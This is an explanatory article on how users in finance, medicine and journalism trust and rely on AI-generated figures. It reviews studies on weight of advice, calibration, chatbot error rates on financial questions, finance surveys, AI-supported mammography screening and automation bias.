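# Trust in Machine-Generated Figures: How Users in Finance, Medicine and Reporting Judge Numbers from AI

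## What well-placed trust in a figure is and how it is measured

A machine-generated figure is a number that an AI system shows to a user, such as a company's profit margin, a drug dose, a patient's risk score or a forecast of next quarter's sales. Many such figures now come from chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and write answers word by word. Research on how people treat these numbers grew out of older work on autopilots, alarms and advice between people. Most of it is about whether people act on correct figures and catch wrong ones.

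In an invented example, an analyst asks a chatbot for a company's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The chatbot answers 14.2%, but the figure in the company's annual filing is 12.4%. The answer is tidily worded, given to one decimal place and normal for a healthy business, and nothing on the screen shows that it is wrong. If the analyst pastes it into a forecast, the forecast profit will be almost 15% too high.

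### Copied, calculated and estimated figures

What "wrong" means here depends on where the 14.2% came from.

The chatbot may have copied the figure. A copied figure is wrong if it differs from its source, and here someone comparing the two numbers would notice that the 2 and the 4 are swapped. It is also wrong if it matches the source but comes from the wrong line, such as last year's margin or one division's margin. Agreement between a displayed figure and its source is called fidelity. A faithful copy repeats any mistake in the filing, so a mark showing that someone checked the figure against the filing does not rule out such a mistake.

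The chatbot may instead have calculated the margin. Suppose the filing shows operating income of $62 million on revenue of $500 million, a margin of 12.4%. If the chatbot added back a one-off restructuring charge of $9 million, it would divide 71 by 500 and get 14.2%. The inputs are real and the division is correct, but the result is an "adjusted" margin, which some analysts want and this one did not ask for. So a reader who checks only the arithmetic of a calculated figure will miss many possible errors.

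Estimated figures are harder to judge because users cannot check them against a document. If a system forecasts next year's margin at 13% and the company later reports 12.1%, that miss alone does not show that the system is unreliable, because every forecast has some error. Users need a series of estimates to tell whether they run too high on average or scatter more widely than expected.

An LLM can also fabricate a figure, producing a number without a source or calculation. On the screen, it looks the same as a copied or calculated figure.

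### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's belief that a system's output is reliable. Reliance is what the person does with the output, whether they accept it, adjust their own estimate towards it, check it or ignore it. Reliance often doesn't match trust. An analyst who believes the chatbot may still open the filing because her employer requires it, while a colleague with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in a number he half doubts.

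The vocabulary comes from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways people mishandle automated systems. Misuse is relying on them too much, which leads people to stop monitoring or make skewed decisions. Disuse is neglecting them, and Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often do both.

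Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) connected these failures to trust. Over-trust, or trust that exceeds what the system can do, leads to misuse. In one of their cases, the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's abilities leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call this shortfall distrust, but under-trust is more exact, since a person can trust a system a good deal and still trust it less than its abilities warrant.

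Calibration, in this tradition, means the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Lee and See credit the idea to work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. Confusingly, computer scientists use the same word for how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system attaches "80% confident" to each of 100 figures and 80 turn out to be correct, the model is well calibrated, but a reader who believes nearly all 100 has poorly calibrated trust. Users can also have well-calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated system, for example when it always claims near-certainty and they have learned from experience to discount that confidence by a third.

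Lee and See add two more properties that are important for figures. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when a system's output ranges from excellent to useless but the user's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A reader whose trust is highly specific might trust a chatbot to divide one number by another but distrust it when it recalls a margin without opening the filing.

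### Weight of advice

For estimates, researchers have a standard way of turning reliance into a number. A participant first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advised figure, then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised figure − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst expects revenue to grow by 4%, an AI system forecasts 7%, and the analyst settles on 6%. The weight she gave the forecast is (6 − 4) / (7 − 4), or about 0.67. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the forecast, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

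The measure requires the user's first estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer close to the model's prediction may come from a large revision, or from a person who already thought something similar and revised nothing. An analyst who ends at 6.9% after seeing 7% could have started at 2% or at 6.9%. The measure therefore suits tasks such as forecasting growth, where users usually have a view of their own to start from. It doesn't suit looking up last year's margin, because users usually have no estimate in mind and making them guess first would change the task.

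The ratio is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is then tiny. Suppose the analyst starts at 6.9% and sees advice of 7.0%. Her weight of advice is 3 if she ends on 7.2% and −1 if she ends on 6.8%. Both changes are small enough to be rounding, yet ratios this extreme could dominate an average that includes a few dozen others. If the advice equals the first estimate, the ratio is undefined.

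When researchers measure how much weight people give to advice, they leave out cases in which the advice is close to the first forecast and limit extreme values. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people make forecasts in an online city-management game, with advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They kept only rounds in which the advice was at least five units from the first forecast, and set weights below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The average weights were 0.38 for the company's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert, differences too small to rule out chance. In this data set, other cut-offs hardly changed these averages. However, setting negative weights to 0 treats a person who moves away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

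A person can have a weight of advice of zero and still have used the advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, they often kept their answer and became more confident in it. They had used the advice as confirmation, which the ratio does not measure. The ratio can therefore miss the influence of a fabricated figure. If an analyst guesses 12%, sees an invented 12.3% and keeps her 12%, her weight of advice is zero, although she now believes more strongly in a number that nobody has checked.

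### The weight that advice deserves

Whether 0.67 is too much or too little depends on how good the two estimates are. Under simple assumptions there is an exact answer. Suppose the person's errors and the machine's errors are independent, and that neither side runs too high or too low on average. Write H for the variance of the human's errors (the average squared error) and M for the variance of the machine's. If the person gives the machine's figure a weight w, the errors of the blended estimate have the variance

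(1 − w)² × H + w² × M

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w) × H + 2w × M = 0

and solving for w gives

best weight = H / (H + M)

or human variance divided by the sum of human and machine variance. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, reach the same formula by asking which true value would make the two estimates most likely.

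If the errors in the analyst's growth forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the machine's have one of 1.5, then the variances are H = 9 and M = 2.25, and the best weight on the machine's figure is 9 / 11.25, or 0.8. The analyst who started at 4% and saw 7% should have gone to 6.4%. By stopping at 6%, she behaved as if the machine's error variance were half her own, when it was a quarter. Liu and Sinchaisri use the same conversion to infer trust from behaviour, on the condition that people combine estimates by weighted averaging.

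The blend that gives the machine's forecast a weight of 0.8 has a standard deviation of about 1.34 points, against 1.5 for the machine alone, so it would be a mistake to discard the weaker human estimate. A plain average of the two would do worse than either the blend or the machine alone, at 1.68. People rarely know the variances, and Bednarik and Schultze work out what happens when they misjudge them. Even if the analyst overrates her own accuracy relative to the machine's by a factor of three, which lowers the forecast's weight to 0.57, the standard deviation rises only to about 1.55.

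All of this depends on errors clustering around the true value. A fabricated figure isn't tied to the true value, so there is no meaningful error variance to put into the formula. Blending makes even less sense for a figure that should have been copied from a source. An analyst who vaguely remembers a margin of 11% and sees 14.2% needs to open the filing, because moving four-fifths of the way to the new figure would give her 13.56%, which appears in no filing.

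Even a small share of bad figures can greatly reduce the best single weight to give machine forecasts. Suppose 95 of every 100 forecasts have the earlier standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the other five are almost made up, with a standard deviation of 15. The overall variance rises from 2.25 to about 13.4, and the best single weight falls from 0.8 to 0.40. That is half the right weight for the 95 good forecasts and about ten times the right weight for the five bad ones. A person who could tell the two sorts apart would gain far more than a person who fine-tuned one weight for all of them.

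The analyst's and the chatbot's errors may also not be independent. If both took their number from the same mistaken news article, they share its error, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the number is right.

### Counting right and wrong figures separately

Researchers define appropriate reliance as accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Measuring either one requires a known right answer for every item, and a study that reports only how often people accepted advice cannot identify either error.

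Readers with the same acceptance rate can differ widely in how well they tell right figures from wrong ones. In a made-up example, a system produces 100 figures, of which 70 are right, and two readers each accept 70. The careful reader accepts the 70 right ones. The other accepts at random, so on average she accepts 70% of the right figures (49) and 70% of the wrong ones (21). The last row of the table adds a reader who accepts everything.

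| Reader | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Random | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The random reader's trust is perfectly calibrated in one sense, because the system is right 70% of the time and she accepts 70% of its figures. But she has no resolution, meaning that she is as likely to accept a wrong figure as a right one, and 21 wrong figures end up in her report.

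The bottom row shows that the reader who accepts everything handles 70 figures correctly and beats the random reader, though she exercises no judgement. Whenever a system is right more than half the time, anything that makes people accept more figures, even a nicer font, will raise their score. An experimenter who looks only at the total could easily mistake the increase for better judgement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in an experiment with real data. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 real listings, shown with photographs, technical data and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts had decided the right answers beforehand, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

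A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another quarter saw "decomposed" advice, which also included separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical data alone. The remaining two groups each saw one of these displays with written explanations added. The decomposed advice was meant to help people notice when the partial verdicts clashed and look harder at the car.

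The share of correct final decisions, which the researchers report as appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% with the bare verdict to 63.1% with decomposed advice, 63.9% with an explanation and 66.9% with both. Taken alone, that looks like a small success for transparency. Mishra and colleagues then split the results by whether the AI was right:

| | Bare verdict | Decomposed advice with explanations |
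|---|---|---|
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct final decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display followed good advice more often but caught bad advice less often. Their overall rate of following the AI rose by 9.2 percentage points, from 64.9% to 74.1%. Because the system is right three times out of four, agreeing with it 9.2 points more often at random would raise the score by 4.6 points, and the actual rise was 5.1. The extra information therefore barely improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. All four groups scored below the 75% that a participant would have achieved by agreeing with the AI on every car.

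The fall in caught errors is less certain than the rise in agreement. The differences in caught errors across the four groups could be due to chance. But when the researchers pooled the groups to isolate the effect of partial verdicts, they found that these verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations had no clear effect on overrides. Decomposing the advice raised the overall score by 2.2 points, which fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

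When the partial verdicts from the photographs and the data agreed, showing them led people to follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed nothing. Yet the researchers had built the set so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement carried no information about correctness. Both partial verdicts also came from the same model. An analyst who asks a chatbot for a margin twice, gets 14.2% both times and feels reassured may be making a similar mistake.

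These participants made yes-or-no judgements about a price rather than producing a figure. The researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers, and participants got no feedback during the task on how well the AI was doing. A credit analyst reading accounts she knows well might catch more errors, but there is little wider evidence on professionals. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. The same arithmetic still applies to professionals. If a bank reports that its staff make better decisions now that they can see an AI's reasoning, the claim means little until someone counts the right and wrong figures separately.

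### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

A great many studies take the much easier approach of asking people how far they trust a system. Lee and See had already warned against reading too much into the answers: "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance." An operator may trust a machine but not use it, either for lack of time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The review by Raees and Papangelis describes the opposite case, in which somebody relies on a system without much trust because the job requires it. They interpret recent experiments as showing that trust scores do not indicate whether people rely on AI appropriately.

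How much people say they trust an adviser can differ widely from how they act on the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the winner's decision would be carried out with real money. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a very large difference for a study of this kind. But the amounts they chose to give did not differ significantly: on average £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

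When advisers suggested a sum, the chatbot and the humans suggested nearly the same amount, about £36 on average, which makes the similar donations less surprising. But the chatbot suggested a sum in 64% of its conversations, compared with 33% for the human advisers. If higher trust led to higher reliance, the chatbot's suggestions should have raised donations more, yet the average donations lean, if anything, the other way. A donation also has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether trust helps or hurts when a figure is wrong. It does show that trust ratings can differ widely with no detectable difference in how much people donate.

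Better wording would not fix a deeper problem with questionnaires, which is that they usually ask for one judgement about a whole system, while people decide whether to rely on each figure separately. The careful reader and the random reader in the example above could both say that they trust the system "about 70%", and both answers would be accurate. The random reader cannot report that she let 21 errors through, because she does not know it. To measure this, a researcher has to know which figures were wrong and record what she did with each of them. That is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter plants the errors, but much harder in an office, where often nobody has checked the figures.

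## How often machine figures are wrong and how they are used at work

Whether someone trusts a system too much depends on how often it is wrong, and that rate varies with the model, the question and what the tester counts as an error. Headlines also tend to mix tests, which compare answers with known correct ones, with surveys, which ask people what they believe about errors. Finance has recent examples of both, many of them from companies that sell remedies for the errors.

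### Chatbots on money questions

In September 2026 the trade press reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models five times each, which produced more than 10,000 answers, and left one retired model out of the headline average. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The questions covered topics such as student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax.

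Saturn found an average pass rate of 43%, where an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a complete answer needs five items and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be right in about 44% of its answers (0.85⁵). The models' real accuracy per item may be higher or lower than 85%, but a 57% failure rate for answers does not mean that 57% of the figures were wrong.

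Most failures were omissions. Answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4% of failures, and answers that were incomplete in some other way made up 37.1%. Together these come to about 32% of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and out-of-date regulatory guidance for 2.3%, or roughly 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. If Saturn filed each failure under only one heading, about a quarter of all answers failed for reasons other than incompleteness.

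Omissions can cost people money even when every figure given is correct. For example, an answer might give the standard annual limit on UK pension contributions but leave out the lower limit for very high earners. A very high earner who follows it could face a tax bill, and checking the figure against the official one would not reveal the problem.

The average also hides large differences between questions and between models, so a user who trusts all chatbots equally on all questions will badly misjudge many of the answers. On the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy and needed no calculation, the models passed 54% of the time. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures, they passed 12% of the time, and Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) adds that some models failed 99% of them. Free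 models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, passed 61% of the time overall but failed 67% of the time on hard questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest free model, failed 82% of the time overall.

Consumers also seem to use AI more where the questions are harder. Research by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that 16% of consumers use AI for personal finance, and that use is higher for investing, debt management and tax planning. Most ask it to summarise, explain or compare, and few let it make decisions for them.

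Saturn has a commercial interest in general-purpose chatbots doing badly at the work its customers do. Its count may still be right, but Saturn chose the all-pass standard, and researchers who used a different standard got more favourable results. In a study described by MIT Sloan, researchers modelled how people's incomes, jobs, investments and taxes change over a lifetime, and used the model as a benchmark for good decisions. They asked 1,000 adults to write prompts seeking advice from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini. The chatbots consistently told people to save while working, draw down savings in retirement, invest heavily in diversified stock funds and hold fewer stocks after 45. They handled shocks such as unemployment less well, and they let portfolios drift when they should have rebalanced them. A chatbot could do fairly well in this study and still fail Saturn's test, because sensible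 general advice doesn't require knowing every tax threshold.

A test of cryptocurrency prices comes closer to measuring wrong figures directly. According to the technology news site DIGIT, chatbots misquoted at least 45 of 50 prices. The average error was under 1% for Grok and for Google's AI Mode, about 3% for ChatGPT, 18% for Claude and 765% for Gemini. These prices change constantly, so a quote that is half a percent out may only be a few minutes old. A delay like that can't explain an average error of 765%, but a single price quoted at nearly 400 times its true value would be enough to produce that average over 50 prices.

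In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? deliberately put a wrong figure in a question to chatbots. It asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, when the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice anyway. Users who make such a mistake themselves are less likely than others to spot it in the answer.

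Results like these go out of date quickly. In 2025 the Walter Bradley Center, an American research centre, put 12 finance questions to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2. VICE reported a best score of 5 out of 12 and a worst of 1.5, and Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2025) stated its conclusion in its title. The best score, 42%, is almost the same as Saturn's average of 43% a year and a half later. Saturn asked different questions and marked them differently, so the similar scores do not show that models failed to improve. Saturn's numbers are ageing too, because developers have released newer models since September.

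### What finance professionals say about errors

Surveys can show how people who work with figures professionally see the risk of errors, but they can't measure how often errors occur. Three surveys from the summer of 2026 seem to contradict one another.

Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84% of executives are at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and that 26% say internal audits have found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. Workiva sells software for preparing financial reports and tracing the numbers in them. It polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives, and separately polled 367 institutional investors, 89% of whom were concerned about the accuracy of AI in company disclosures.

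*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) covers a survey by Macabacus, which makes software for building and checking financial models and presentations. 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of that 62%, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", so they were guessing about errors that nobody had found. The company's press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (Macabacus, 2026), presents this belief as something respondents "say" happened and leaves out the internal decision-makers. Macabacus surveyed its own users, and the release gives their total number, 75,000, but not how many answered. People who already pay for checking software may worry about errors more than others in finance do.

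ACCA's *Enabling finance insight*, produced with Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, found the highest level of concern. Of the 1,600 finance professionals surveyed, 93% were concerned about the integrity and verifiability of AI-generated insights, according to ANI's *93% of Finance Professionals Question AI Insights* (2026). Both accountancy bodies train and certify accountants, and their report recommends more investment in training. It also found that 72% of respondents had only basic generative AI skills or none, so many may have had little experience on which to base either trust or doubt.

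### How confidence and concern coexist

Part of the contradiction comes from how the questions were worded. Workiva counted anyone who was "at least somewhat" confident, a group made up of 45% who were very confident and 39% who were somewhat confident, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. Other surveys of finance chiefs asked about stronger forms of trust. Rillion's *2026 AI in Finance Report* (2026), from a finance-software vendor that surveyed 250 American finance leaders, asked whether they were comfortable letting AI act independently. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *CFOs Don't Trust AI. Here's Why* covers a Wakefield Research survey that asked about complete trust.

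| What finance leaders agreed to | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat confident in AI output without human review | 84% | Workiva |
| Very confident in it | 45% | Workiva |
| Comfortable letting AI act independently | 39% | Rillion |
| Completely trust AI to deliver accurate accounting data on its own | 14% | Wakefield Research |

The surveys reached different people, so the wording may not explain the whole drop from 84% to 14%. Still, the same executive could easily say yes to the top row and no to the bottom one. Similarly, an accountant can be "concerned" about the integrity of AI output and still think most of it is right.

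The 26% in Workiva's survey is also weaker evidence of unreliable outputs than it seems, because it is the share of companies with at least one known error, not the share of outputs that were wrong. Suppose a company issues 150 AI-assisted documents a year, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of containing an error that review misses. The chance of at least one such error in a year is 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰, or about 26%. An executive there could reasonably be very confident in any single document. But internal audits catch only some errors, so the true share of companies with an error that got past review is probably higher than 26%.

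Some people do hold both views at once. Accounting Today also cites a December 2025 survey by Parseur, which sells software for extracting data from documents. In it, 88% of American business leaders were confident in the accuracy of the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, and 69% said they found errors in data taken from documents at least sometimes. At least 57% must therefore have given both answers. The same calculation for Workiva's figures gives a minimum of only 10%.

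Junko Swain, Workiva's chief accounting officer, suggested to Accounting Today that executives are confident about AI in general but less so about its use in their own organisation. Only 11% of them thought their data was good enough for AI. This explanation fits the numbers, but Workiva sells data controls and so has an interest in promoting it. A simpler explanation is that many firms don't keep a record of AI's errors. KPMG (2026), the audit and consulting firm, found that only 29% of organisations track where their use of AI fails. Without such a record, executives can base their confidence only on the errors they happen to learn about, and nobody can say whether 84% is too high.

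According to PYMNTS (2026), the share of finance chiefs who cited errors and output issues with generative AI fell from 80% in July to 35% in December. PYMNTS interprets this as a sign that companies are learning to manage the technology. Better models could also explain the fall, as could staff checking the output less carefully.

### Where the figures go and who checks them

Financial firms use AI mostly for back-office work. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the most common uses at pilot stage or beyond were process automation (79%) and data visualisation (75%), and four of the top five were back-office functions. So the first person to see a wrong figure is often an employee, who may pass it on in a chart or spreadsheet that no longer shows where the figure came from.

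In the Macabacus survey, 87% of respondents used AI daily or weekly to produce financial models and client presentations, and 85% spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated material before it went to a client. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a similar burden from a survey by the financial-software company Datarails, in which most finance chiefs did not trust AI to produce material ready for the board. Respondents estimated their own time, and half an hour of checking could mean tracing every number or rereading the text. Neither survey measured how many errors the checking caught, so we can't tell whether it was worthwhile.

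Most of this checking depends on individuals. Only 23% of firms in the Macabacus survey had what the company calls comprehensive guardrails, meaning approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and a structured review. Among frequent AI users, 36% worked at firms with none. When asked what would make them more confident, 27% of respondents chose a full record of the AI's changes, 27% chose mandatory human review, and 25% chose automatic checks inside the tools they already use, a type of product Macabacus sells.

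Junior staff were also more likely than senior staff to say AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations (43% of analysts and associates, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors). Randall reads this as a risk, because the people who produce the work are more confident than those who review it. The difference could equally be healthy, since a doubtful reviewer is more likely to look closely. Settling the matter would require a count of the errors each group let through, which the survey lacks.

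### A risk score in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that measured what happened when radiologists used a machine's risk score. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and they decided which women to call back.

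This routing saves work because few examinations get the top score. If one in ten does, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% cut. The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers, were found between screenings. They were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It therefore also rises if radiologists find more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so the results are stronger evidence of better detection than of better health.

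A risk score is an estimate, so one healthy woman with a score of 10 does not show that the software is faulty. The trial tested the score together with a rule for using it, and the rule limited the harm a misleading score could do. A woman with cancer and a low score still had one reader instead of two. That reader is imperfect protection, since clinicians in experiments sometimes follow wrong advice. The software was also a specialist system for reading images, so its success does not show how often a chatbot gets a dose right.

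### Figures in news answers

Broadcasters have tested chatbots by having journalists assess their answers. For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, including wrong numbers and dates. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers; 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

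Like Saturn's 57%, the 45% covers much more than wrong figures. An answer that gave the right unemployment rate but linked to the wrong article would count towards it. The 20% is closer to a rate of factual error, but it still applies to whole answers, which may contain many figures or none. Bad sourcing still matters for figures, because a reader who follows the link to check a number won't find it there. Broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because chatbots compete with them for readers. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the percentages describe the chatbots of 2025.

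## Why people accept wrong figures

Over-trust begins before readers have thought about whether a figure is right, because its digits and the text around it can make it look well founded. Readers then shift their own estimates towards the figure, and later experience with the system often fails to correct this trust. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong suggestions and count how many doctors follow them. Most of those suggestions were categories or written diagnoses, so they are only indirect evidence about numbers.

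### Exact digits, fluent text and faith in machines

The chatbot's 14.2% margin in the earlier example has a decimal place, which makes it look measured. Precision is a useful clue when a figure comes from a person. Someone who says a company has 4,312 employees is more likely to have looked it up than someone who says "about 4,000". Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people take precise estimates as a sign of confidence. This clue is unreliable with an LLM, which can give an invented figure as many digits as a copied one. However, the estimates in these experiments came from people, and readers may treat a machine's decimals differently.

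A chatbot also surrounds its figures with confident, well-written sentences. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers it plausible that fluent language makes output seem more certain than it is, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments on explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that Umerenkov and colleagues found physicians agreed more often with diagnoses when an LLM explained them, even though the explanations contained errors.

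But more text does not always make an error more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, most of them with text advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (about 63 words), another saw step-by-step reasoning (189 words), and a third saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification (209 words). When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the short answer 31% of the time, the step-by-step reasoning 30% of the time, and the list's top diagnosis 80% of the time. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and those in the lists may have been harder to spot.

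Many people also think machines are good with numbers. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann showed in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem objective than for tasks that seem subjective, and calculating a growth rate seems highly objective. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people given numerical advice moved further towards it when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

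Later results are mixed. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), Japanese-speaking crowdworkers made yes-or-no predictions with advice from AI models that were right 70% of the time. When they disagreed with a single model, they switched to its answer 54% of the time for predictions about a stranger's income, but only 43% of the time for predictions about whether a speed-dater wanted a second meeting. That fits the idea that people rely on AI more for objective tasks. They switched only 33% of the time for predictions about whether a defendant would reoffend, which fits less well, and some said they could not leave such a judgement to a machine. In the city-management game described earlier, people gave an AI's numerical forecasts no more weight than a human expert's.

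People also follow wrong advice when they think a person wrote it. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Faith in machines may add to the influence of a wrong figure, but people can accept one without it.

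### How a figure changes the reader's own estimate

Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. In the classic experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Janiszewski and Uy reported in *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* (2008) that people move less far from a precise anchor than from a round one. Exact digits may therefore mislead people both by suggesting knowledge and by acting as a stronger anchor.

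A chatbot's figure is usually a better guide than a random number, so moving an estimate towards it often makes sense. But this shift, called anchoring, also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose an analyst would have guessed a margin of 11%, but a chatbot first gives her the wrong figure of 14.2%. She now feels that 13% sounds about right, so 14.2% looks only slightly high. The figure has changed the judgement she uses to check it, though she thinks that judgement is independent.

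Writing down an estimate first may protect against this, though that estimate can become an anchor too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents graded mammograms without AI. Four weeks later they graded them again, this time seeing the AI's output and their own earlier grades, and changed only 9.7% of 2,230 grades. Nobody regraded without AI, so it's unclear how many of the changes were due to the AI and how many to second thoughts. The study also measured changes in grades, whereas the wheel-of-fortune effect was found in numbers.

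### Doctors and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each one, apparently from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

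Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8%, or about 2 of the 12, when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These results show that experienced professionals can follow wrong suggestions in their own field, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez points out that the system's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. If a real system is wrong in 2% of cases and readers follow four-fifths of its errors, they will follow a wrong suggestion in 1.6% of readings, compared with 24% at an error rate of 30%. But readers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they have less reason to look for them.

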